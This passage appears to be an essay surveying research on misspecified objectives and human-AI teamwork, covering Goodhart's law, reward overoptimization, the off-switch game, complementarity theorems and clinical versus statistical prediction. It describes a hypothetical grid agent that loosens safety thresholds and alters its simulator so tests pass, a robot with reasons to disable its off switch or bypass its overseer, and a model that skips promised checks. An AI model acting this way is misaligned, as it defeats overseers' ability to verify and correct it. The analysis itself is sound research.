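This is good mathematical support for keeping people involved in setting objectives, and it makes Wiener's point about speed precise. However, the person's task is difficult, because she has to notice that conversation is disappearing and know at each stage which attribute matters most.

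### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it under hard optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

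- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scorers also means choosing the luckiest. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team picks its players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but they won't stand out at basketball as much as they do in height.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a rule that predicts damage from its readings fails in the worst storms.
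- **Causal.** Changing the measure does not change the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anybody anything.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the measure. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them.

The ward is closest to the extremal form, because more treatment indicated a better ward only while there were idle hours to use. The regressional form is unavoidable whenever a measure is imperfect, but it is often mild. The tall players, for example, are still better than players picked at random.

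In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect in systems that learn from a model of human preferences. As optimisation continued, the score from that model kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes as an important limitation that the "true" score came from another fixed model that stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues considered their systems too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and warned that the pattern might change once systems could.

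### When hard optimisation is harmless

Whether a flawed measure does harm depends largely on how often it is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They then look only at the options with the highest M and ask whether M still tracks G among them.

If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones almost never occur, so an option with an outstanding score is probably a very good option that also had some luck. The correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a heavy tail, enormous ones occasionally occur, and an outstanding score is more likely to come from one of them. When that tail is heavier than the tail of the goal, M and G can become negatively correlated among the top scorers,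 in which case further optimisation does harm.

The distribution of errors makes a very large difference in practice. Suppose a measure has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal, which most people would consider excellent. With heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting less than about the top 14% may be counterproductive. With bell-curve errors, their formula implies that selection is safe until only about one option in 50 billion remains.

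That work mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the top options, but the goal keeps improving. They call this benign Goodhart. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, raising an already high threshold for M by one point raises G by about 0.8 points. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and pushing M upwards drives the goal to its minimum.

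So Goodhart's law is a tendency with known exceptions, and anyone who cites it against a particular system ought to discuss that system's errors. The tail of the error is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true goal directly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which tasks have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when an algorithm changes the environment it operates in, as a video recommender may change what its users like.

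### How much a safe objective would have to contain

An obvious response is to write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences such an objective would need. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and an agent skilled enough to find whatever scores highest. They set the threshold for catastrophe at or below the result an agent would get by acting blindly. Blind action is fairly safe in their setting because doing real damage takes competence, and an untrained humanoid robot, for example, just falls over.

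Their main theorem has the form

I ≥ D / p.

Here *I* is the number of bits of information about people's true preferences that the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer. The last term, *p*, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Designers can't specify just one good outcome, because it may be unreachable, so they need a list of roughly 1/*p* alternatives.

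Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Designers could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

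They suggest that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate is the least convincing part of the argument. D reflects how hard it is to find *some* good outcome, and if good outcomes are fairly common, finding one takes far less information than describing it in full. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalise much more freely than that, and someone who objects to one blackout, for example, will object to most others.

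Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even an objective that contains very little information can lead to better results than blind action if the agent optimises it gently enough. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version. However, these limits may also prevent a system from finding the best solutions.

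### Machines that are uncertain about the objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and treat human choices as evidence about it. He set out the proposal for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The proposal addresses a problem with fixed objectives. A robot can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, or as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't fear death.

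Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Russell as a co-author, turned the proposal into a simple game. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It doesn't know U, but its aim is to make the person as well off as possible. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The advantage of waiting is

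Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where E is the robot's expectation and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth +10 and 40% to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. A perfectly rational person would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 6, and Δ is 4. With such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

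If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10*e*, so waiting beats acting only if she errs in fewer than 40% of cases. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess is.

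Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they use a more realistic pattern of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version where the person sends signals about her preferences. It finds that if her rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

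A robot's confidence may be mistaken. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, and the person errs in 10% of cases. The robot calculates an expected value of 8.5 for waiting and 9 for acting, so it acts. The true expected values are 5 for waiting and 2 for acting. A robot that keeps learning will also tend to grow more certain, and the more certain it is, the lower the rate of human error that will lead it to bypass the person.

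The game also assumes that engineers have already given the robot the aim of serving the person, which is much of what they were trying to achieve. It further assumes that U exists before the person chooses. If Chang is right about hard choices, Sal's decision about chemotherapy may have no such value until she commits herself. A machine would still have good reason to wait for her decision, but the decision would not reveal a preference she already had.

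### Knowing a value and acting on it

The genies and talismans in Wiener's essay took wishes literally, whereas a language model can point out that a factory owner presumably wants to sell his bottles. Some people conclude that the old worry is out of date because models have learned human values from an enormous amount of human writing. The study in which readers slightly preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to a newspaper ethicist's suggests that a model's advice can reflect values people recognise.

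But a machine can know what people value without pursuing it, just as a student who writes an excellent essay on academic honesty may still cheat. Knowing what people value is a matter of prediction, and Bostrom's thesis already allows any level of skill at prediction to be combined with almost any goal. A model could explain better than any manager why patients need somebody to talk to, even if its training rewarded only hours of treatment. GPT-4 argued both for and against growth hormone for the same boy, depending on the prompt, although its medical knowledge was the same each time.

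*The Compliance Gap* (2026) analyses how this separation can survive training. Suppose the reward depends only on the text a model writes, while the user cares only about what the model then does. A model that promises to check every file and does so gets the same reward as one that makes the same promise and skips half. Developers can reward the behaviour instead, but they then need to measure it, and that measure will be a proxy too.

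The objection is still partly right. A model that learns by imitating people picks up some of how they act, as well as what they say they value. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to imitation, which scores actions. Many developers imitate first, then train for outcomes while penalising large departures from the imitating model. That starting point is much better than an arbitrary goal. How much of it survives heavy training for outcomes is an empirical question that these theorems don't answer.

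### From the theorems to real systems

Most of the results that show harm describe an agent that maximises its objective exactly, or gets ever closer to doing so, but real systems do neither. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system doesn't fully satisfy even the objective its developers trained it on, and that this objective is at best a proxy for what they wanted. Imperfect optimisation may keep a system away from the worst extremes, but it also means that the training objective alone is not enough to predict what the system will do.

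Developers usually stop training a model and release it in a form that no longer changes. Marklund and colleagues say such a model isn't explicitly optimising anything, but they leave open when it might behave as if it were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually causes harm if it never stops, but their theorem doesn't establish when, and a system that stops while the ward still has idle hours does only good. Real systems have pursued the wrong measures, but finding out how often this happens requires records of what they did.

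The theorems are also not specific to machines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare their robot to an employee with badly designed incentives, a problem management researchers were writing about in 1975. A human manager whose bonus depended only on hours of treatment might cut conversation too. But unlike the scheduling system, she could walk through the ward, see that the patients had nobody to talk to, and tell the hospital that its target was wrong. She would need the time to visit the ward and the authority to change the target.

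## The mathematics of when a person and an AI together beat either alone

The manager who visits the ward can correct the scheduling system because she sees something it has no data on. A person working with an AI's predictions needs a similar advantage. Because predictions can later be scored as right or wrong, researchers have proved when that advantage is enough for the two together to beat either alone.

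### The standard measure

The usual definition of complementarity relies on loss, a number that rises with the size or frequency of errors. Let L_H be the person's loss when working alone, L_AI the AI's and L_T the team's, all on the same cases. In the definition that Ferrario and colleagues set out, the team achieves complementarity if

L_T < min{L_H, L_AI}.

A team that chooses between a person's answer and an AI's can beat both only if each does better than the other on some cases. Suppose a hospital takes equal numbers of ankle and wrist scans. A doctor misreads 10% of the ankles and 30% of the wrists, and an AI misreads 30% of the ankles and 10% of the wrists. Each is wrong 20% of the time overall, but if the doctor reads the ankles and the AI reads the wrists, the error rate falls to 10%. If the AI were better at both, assigning either type of scan to the doctor would add errors.

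In 2022, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi proved a general version of this point, which Ferrario (2026) summarises in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They assume that the team's loss on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's. Complementarity is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if each party's error rate is the same on all types.

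Ferrario also proposes a stricter benchmark, which takes the smaller of the two losses in each case. This is the score of an imaginary judge who always knows whether the person or the AI is closer to the truth. A team that only chooses between the two answers can equal that judge but never beat it, while a team that estimates a quantity can sometimes do better. If a house is worth £300,000 and the person estimates £280,000 and the AI £330,000, their average of £305,000 is closer than either estimate. With a yes-or-no question, the truth lies at one end of the probability scale, so a probability between the two estimates is never better than the closer one. The benchmark is too strict a standard for real teams, because nobody knows in advance who is right, but it shows how much a team could still gain.

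### Why no fixed rule is safe

In the scan example, the hospital knows who is better at what, but a hospital often has only two probabilities, one from the doctor and one from the AI, and must turn them into a decision. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) studies whether any fixed rule can do this safely, such as averaging the two probabilities and rounding the result, or siding with whichever party is more confident. The paper assumes that both parties are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the patients to whom a party gives a 70% chance of illness are ill.

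"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" considers fixed rules that combine a person's and an AI's calibrated probabilities into a single yes-or-no prediction. It proves that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the *less* accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Complementarity requires doing better than the more accurate party, and almost every rule cannot guarantee even matching the less accurate one.

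Their proof contains a recipe for building the bad situations. A small one starts with nine patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | healthy | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.54 |
| 1 | ill | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | ill | 1 | 3/4 | 0.88 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives three patients a one-in-three chance of illness, and one of them is ill. The AI gives eight patients a three-in-four chance, and six of them are ill. Alone, the doctor classifies her three doubtful patients as healthy and makes one mistake. The AI classifies its eight as ill and makes two. Averaging their estimates also makes two mistakes, because it classifies both healthy patients as ill.

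If we add nine more patients with the roles of doctor and AI reversed, the doctor and the AI each make three mistakes alone over all 18 patients. Averaging makes four mistakes, and siding with the more confident party makes the same four.

A party's probability can be right on average and still be badly wrong once we know the other party's. Whenever one party gives 1/3 and the other gives 3/4, the patient is healthy, although neither number alone shows this. A hospital that had kept records of such pairs would know this and could classify all 18 patients correctly. Peng and colleagues therefore see learning from joint records as the most promising way around the theorem. Another way is for the two parties to make independent errors. Condorcet relied on independence in 1785 when he proved that a majority of fairly reliable jurors does better than any one of them, but we can't assume independence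 when a doctor and an AI read the same notes.

Certainty is also an exception, because it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A hospital could let the AI decide by default and have the doctor override it only when she is certain, as she would be if she had seen the broken leg. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it might be far too high in the cases where the AI disagrees.

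The theorem shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are. It also depends on scoring answers as either right or wrong. If the team reports a probability and the score is squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party. Whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers is still open.

### Learning when to hand over

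One method that does use joint records is learning to defer. A system learns, case by case, whether to answer by itself or pass the case to a person. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces the method to Madras and colleagues in 2018. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the ideal rule, which is to hand over a case when

P(person is right | x) > P(AI's best answer is right | x),

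where *x* is everything the system can observe about the case. Content moderation often works roughly like this: a model removes obviously prohibited posts and sends the ambiguous ones to people.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, to apply the rule, the system must sort cases finely enough to pick out all those where the person does better. The more specialised her expertise, the more the system has to learn about it. In the extreme, it could predict her answers so well that her input would be unnecessary.

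The opposite problem occurs when the doctor knows something the system cannot observe. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of scan. The doctor is right 95% of the time if she remembers the patient's history and 60% if she doesn't, and each happens half the time. Her average is 77.5%, so the system keeps all these scans and the team is right 80% of the time. If she could take the scans of patients whose history she remembers, the team would be right 87.5% of the time. A system that alone decides which cases to refer to her will miss many broken-leg cases, because it has no record of the decisive fact. She can't catch them either, because she never sees the cases it keeps.

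### Eight patterns of right and wrong

More often the doctor sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision herself. She can look at the scan again or ask the patient a question, so she isn't applying a fixed rule to two probabilities, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out success. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse this arrangement without assuming anything about how she thinks. For a yes-or-no question, they record whether her first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. Two of their clinical cases produced these counts:

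| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | everyone right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | person rightly overrules the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | person wrongly gives way to the AI | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | person rightly gives way to the AI | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | person wrongly overrules the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
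| 000 | everyone wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Human correction holds if 101 is more common than 010, meaning that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not. Algorithmic correction holds if 011 is more common than 100, meaning that when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

Suppose first that the person never changes an answer on which she and the AI agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity then occurs exactly when both corrections hold. Counting the cases shows why. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a right answer in each 101 case and loses one in each 010 case. Compared with the person alone, it gains one in each 011 case and loses one in each 100 case.

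People do sometimes change an agreed answer, so the general theorem includes those cases too. Complementarity is equivalent to

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001) and
P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then with the answer of a simulated AI. When they disagreed with the AI, keeping their own answer was right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so human correction fails. Switching to the AI's answer was right 46 times and wrong 21 times, so algorithmic correction holds. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, but they would have been right 80% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

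In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of lesions with the help of a real AI tool. Accuracy was 77% for the endoscopists alone, 73% for the AI alone and 80% for the two together. When the two disagreed, siding with the endoscopist was right 954 times and wrong 251 times, and siding with the AI was right 827 times and wrong 540 times, so both choices were right more often than wrong. Part of the gain came from the 418 times the endoscopists changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, as 245 of those changes were for the better.

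Three of the seven cases showed complementarity:

| Case | Person | AI | Together | Siding with the person: right / wrong | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | no |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | no |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | no |
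| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | yes |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | yes |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | yes |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven cases, so the outcome depended on human correction. Human correction failed in the four cases where the AI was more accurate than the people and held in the three where it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can make people less willing to correct it, and the team then loses whatever they could have added.

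The counts support the pattern better than they support that explanation. In the four failures, people kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The radiologists wrongly gave way to the AI only 21 times but wrongly overruled it 238 times, which looks more like stubbornness than deference. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI will be right in most disagreements, so a person who often overrules it has to be good at recognising when it is wrong, and these radiologists weren't good enough at this.

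In the knee study, the team could have gained a lot by choosing better between the radiologist's answer and the AI's. At least one of the two was right 95% of the time, so Ferrario's imaginary judge would have scored 95%, while the team scored 77%. Some of that gap is luck that no real team could exploit, because even if two people guessed at random on yes-or-no questions, at least one would be right 75% of the time.

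The ulcerative colitis study shows that a team can achieve complementarity without relying on the AI appropriately. When the AI was right and they were wrong, people rejected its advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times. They still achieved complementarity because they were good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

The theorem is little more than a method of counting. A hospital can use it to identify which disagreements to count, but not to predict whether a new team will handle them well. The seven cases are illustrations, not a controlled comparison, and five used a simulated AI. The tasks and people also differed between cases, so the cases are weak evidence that an AI's strength *causes* human correction to fail.

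### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong by treating the AI's agreement as new evidence when both relied on the same information, an error economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor suspects a fracture because of a line in an old radiology report, and the AI then warns of a fracture because of the same line. If the warning makes her much more confident, she has counted that line twice.

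Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of this mistake for yes-or-no questions. The person and the AI each hold a number of small pieces of evidence. Four quantities determine how well they do together:

- **Capability**, τ, measures how much evidence a party has. A party with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)) when working alone, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
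- **Overlap**, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- **Trust**, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence compared with what a rational person would give it, given the overlap she perceives. Full trust is β = 1.
- **Awareness** of the overlap runs from full awareness to complete correlation neglect, where she treats all the AI's evidence as new.

With complete neglect, the accuracy of the pair is

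Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) ),

where τ_H is the person's capability and τ_A the AI's. The last term under the square root is the penalty for double counting, and it grows with the overlap.

A person with capability 1 is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI with capability 0.5 is right 69.1% of the time. Suppose she trusts the AI fully and ignores any overlap between its evidence and hers. With no overlap, the formula gives Φ(1.5/√3), so the pair is right 80.7% of the time, more often than either alone. If she already has all the AI's evidence, it gives Φ(1.5/√5), or 74.9%, which is worse than she does alone. At 75% overlap, the pair is as accurate as she is alone. A rational person facing full overlap would ignore the AI and stay at 76.0%, so double counting lowers her accuracy by about one percentage point.

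Kong and colleagues divide the possibilities into three regions according to who is most accurate. They call these complementarity (the pair), impairment (the person alone) and automation (the AI alone). For the same person, with full trust and complete neglect, the boundaries in terms of the AI's own accuracy are:

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Pair does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
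| none | never | always | never |
| 50% | never | AI below 81.6% | AI above 81.6% |
| 90% | AI below 73.6% | AI from 73.6% to 76.8% | AI above 76.8% |

With 90% overlap, complementarity requires an AI almost exactly as accurate as the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* states the general condition that an improving AI must become good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace her.

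A better AI can make the pair less accurate. With 90% overlap, improving the AI's accuracy from 58.8% to 65.1% lowers the pair's accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%, because the person double-counts more evidence and gets little new evidence. Further improvements eventually raise it again. MIT's press release on WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, says that high overlap and high neglect make the team worse than either party alone. The theorem doesn't support that, because under complete neglect the pair in this model never does worse than the weaker party. The extreme failures that Peng and colleagues constructed require more unusual patterns of evidence than the bell curves Kong and colleagues assume.

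Some distrust can help a person who double-counts evidence she shares with the AI. If she gives the AI's evidence half weight, her accuracy rises from 74.9% to 75.6% when that evidence fully overlaps with her own, but falls from 80.7% to 79.8% when there is no overlap. So whether she should trust the AI more or less depends partly on how much of its evidence she already has.

Software that combines the two answers can make the same mistake. A common method multiplies the AI's probabilities by the rates at which the person confuses one answer with another. It assumes that, given the true answer, the person's judgement and the AI's are independent. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if the AI already extracts everything the shared data contain, adding an informative human answer in this way makes the combined probabilities wrong. In their experiment with real people's labels for photographs,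 the best-calibrated AI never gave the best combined predictions. With skin images, they simulated a person who saw only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion. This evidence differed from the AI's, and better calibration of the AI did improve the combined predictions.

### What workers did with an AI's answers

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the response of one of two AI models, then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 such pairs of answers from 315 workers.

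Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI, a large augmentation. But with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the pair scored 85.1% and the AI alone 88.4%, which puts the pair in the automation region. With Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, the pair scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, too close to tell apart.

Estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight a rational person would have. That may exaggerate their distrust, because Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right over up to 50 attempts. A worker who saw one response couldn't know that rate, so some caution was reasonable.

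Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. They suggest that the workers could read and judge the weaker model's reasoning, which the rule could not. This is modest evidence that people add something when they examine an answer, even if they are poor at weighing it.

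ChatBench provides less evidence about double counting. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too low for neglecting it to do much damage. The data rule out complete neglect of the overlap but don't show how much of it workers noticed. Overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. It is probably higher when a radiologist and an AI examine the same image, so experiments with radiologists are a better test of this part of the model.

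### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Kong and colleagues' model assumes that the person knows how capable the AI is, but she may not when the AI or the task is new. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider someone who knows how her own estimates relate to the truth and to the AI's estimates, but knows only a lower limit on how well the AI's estimates track the truth. They look for a way of using the AI that is guaranteed to beat ignoring it. This is a guarantee of augmentation, because they compare the pair only with the person alone.

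For numerical estimates scored by squared error, a guaranteed gain from adjusting her estimate towards the AI's requires

γ < δ · v.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is error. If δ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.2, γ must be below 0.1. The condition always holds if her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If they tend to err together, she can be sure of gaining only if the AI is accurate enough or her own estimates contain enough error. If she knew exactly how accurate the AI was, almost any new information in its answers would help her.

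Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predictions of social science experiment results. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Prompting the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even so, the best guaranteed combination reduced the error of recalibrated human forecasts by less than 1% on ForecastBench and by about 6.5% for the experiments. Prompting appears to be a weak substitute for training an AI to supply what people miss.

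### What the measure leaves out

All these results use accuracy or some other loss, so Ferrario and colleagues' objections still apply. A hospital learns only afterwards whether a team achieved complementarity, and a team can achieve it and still perform poorly. A past result may also stop holding if the hospital updates its AI or its doctors change how they use it.

A person and an AI can make fewer errors together than either would alone and still be unfair to some groups. Suppose a doctor and an AI each misjudge 10% of patients in every group. Together they misjudge 8% of a majority of 900 patients and 20% of a minority of 100. The team makes 92 errors where either alone would make 100, so it achieves complementarity even though the error rate for the minority has doubled.

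To take account of the size of the gain and its cost, Ferrario and colleagues suggest calculating a net gain,

min{L_H, L_AI} − L_T − k·c,

where *c* is the cost of working together, such as staff time, and *k* is the reduction in loss that an institution requires for each unit of cost. In the ulcerative colitis study, the pair got about one more case right in every 62 than the doctors did alone. If consulting the AI added two minutes per case, each extra correct answer would take about two hours of a doctor's time.

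That might be worthwhile in a cancer clinic but wasteful in a forensic laboratory, where Ferrario and colleagues imagine an expert comparing voices on recordings. She and her software already agree in most cases, so further checking would delay trials while barely improving accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, but to treat it as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside checks on fairness, training and updates. Setting *k* requires a value judgement about how much delay a correct answer is worth.

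## Comparisons of people and algorithms deciding separately

Testing whether a human-AI team outperforms both its members requires scoring each member alone. Psychologists were making this kind of comparison in the 1950s to settle whether an expert or a formula should make a given prediction. Their results, and newer ones on language models, bear on the complementarity argument's premises that people alone fall short and that AI alone does too.

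### Meehl's comparison

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where prisoners with long enough sentences came up for release after serving half the maximum term. In clinical prediction, an official reads a prisoner's file, talks to him and forms an impression of whether he will reoffend. In statistical prediction, a clerk enters a few facts, such as the number of past convictions, into a formula based on what earlier prisoners did.

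In his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl found about 20 studies in which practitioners and a formula predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The practitioners never clearly did better. One study concerned psychiatric patients' response to shock therapy. The hospital staff had probably influenced the official ratings of who improved, which would have made their predictions look more accurate, but the formula was still much more accurate.

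In 1966, Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to studies in which the practitioner also had interviews or other information that the formula lacked, and he still found no advantage for the practitioner. This addresses the objection that practitioners usually have more information than a formula uses.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared practitioners' predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the practitioners did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The practitioners' experience made little difference to the results. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly"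 to agree with the early ones.

In many of the studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate, so "formulas beat experts" is a slight exaggeration. Even then, there is usually good reason to use the formula, because it costs almost nothing to run.

### Why simple formulas did so well

A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a person may judge the same file differently on Monday and on Friday. Suppose a rule's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. A practitioner has the same rule in mind but applies it inconsistently, so her predictions have a correlation of 0.66 with the rule's. If the inconsistency is random, her predictions have a correlation of 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33 with the outcomes.

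Real judges have done about as badly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, discusses a study in which people predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student:

| Method of prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| People's own predictions | 0.33 |
| Formula that copies the weights those people used | 0.50 |
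| Formula with random weights | 0.51 |
| Formula with weights fitted to other students' grades | 0.57 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.60 |

The formula in the second row was derived entirely from the judgements of the people it outperformed, so its advantage must come from applying their policy consistently. Only the size of the random weights was random, and each fact still counted in the right direction. Equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones, probably because fitting to a small group also picks up chance patterns in that group.

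So an expert's knowledge was valuable mostly for choosing which facts to consider and deciding whether each one counts for or against an outcome. People were much worse at combining the facts. In the shock therapy study, some of the inputs to the equation were vague impressions that psychiatric staff had formed of the patients. The formula could not have produced these impressions, but it combined them better than the staff did.

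Experts could still have outperformed the formulas by spotting broken-leg cases, but in parole or psychiatry truly decisive facts are rare and facts that only look decisive are common. Suppose a formula is right in 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An expert correctly overrules it in all ten cases with a real broken leg, which gains ten right answers. She also overrules it in 40 cases because of facts that turn out not to matter. The formula was right in 30 of those, its usual rate, so she loses 30 right answers and gains ten. She ends up with 740 right answers, ten fewer than the formula alone.

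In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to a formula make too many. Grove and colleagues' results fit this argument. Practitioners did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview, where one would expect to learn of facts that justify an exception, such as a broken leg.

These studies are strong evidence that people alone fall short at prediction, but mostly not because they have too much information to read, as is usually claimed. People can predict less accurately than a formula even when they have only ten facts about a student, far fewer than 359 notes, so giving them less information would not by itself fix their judgement.

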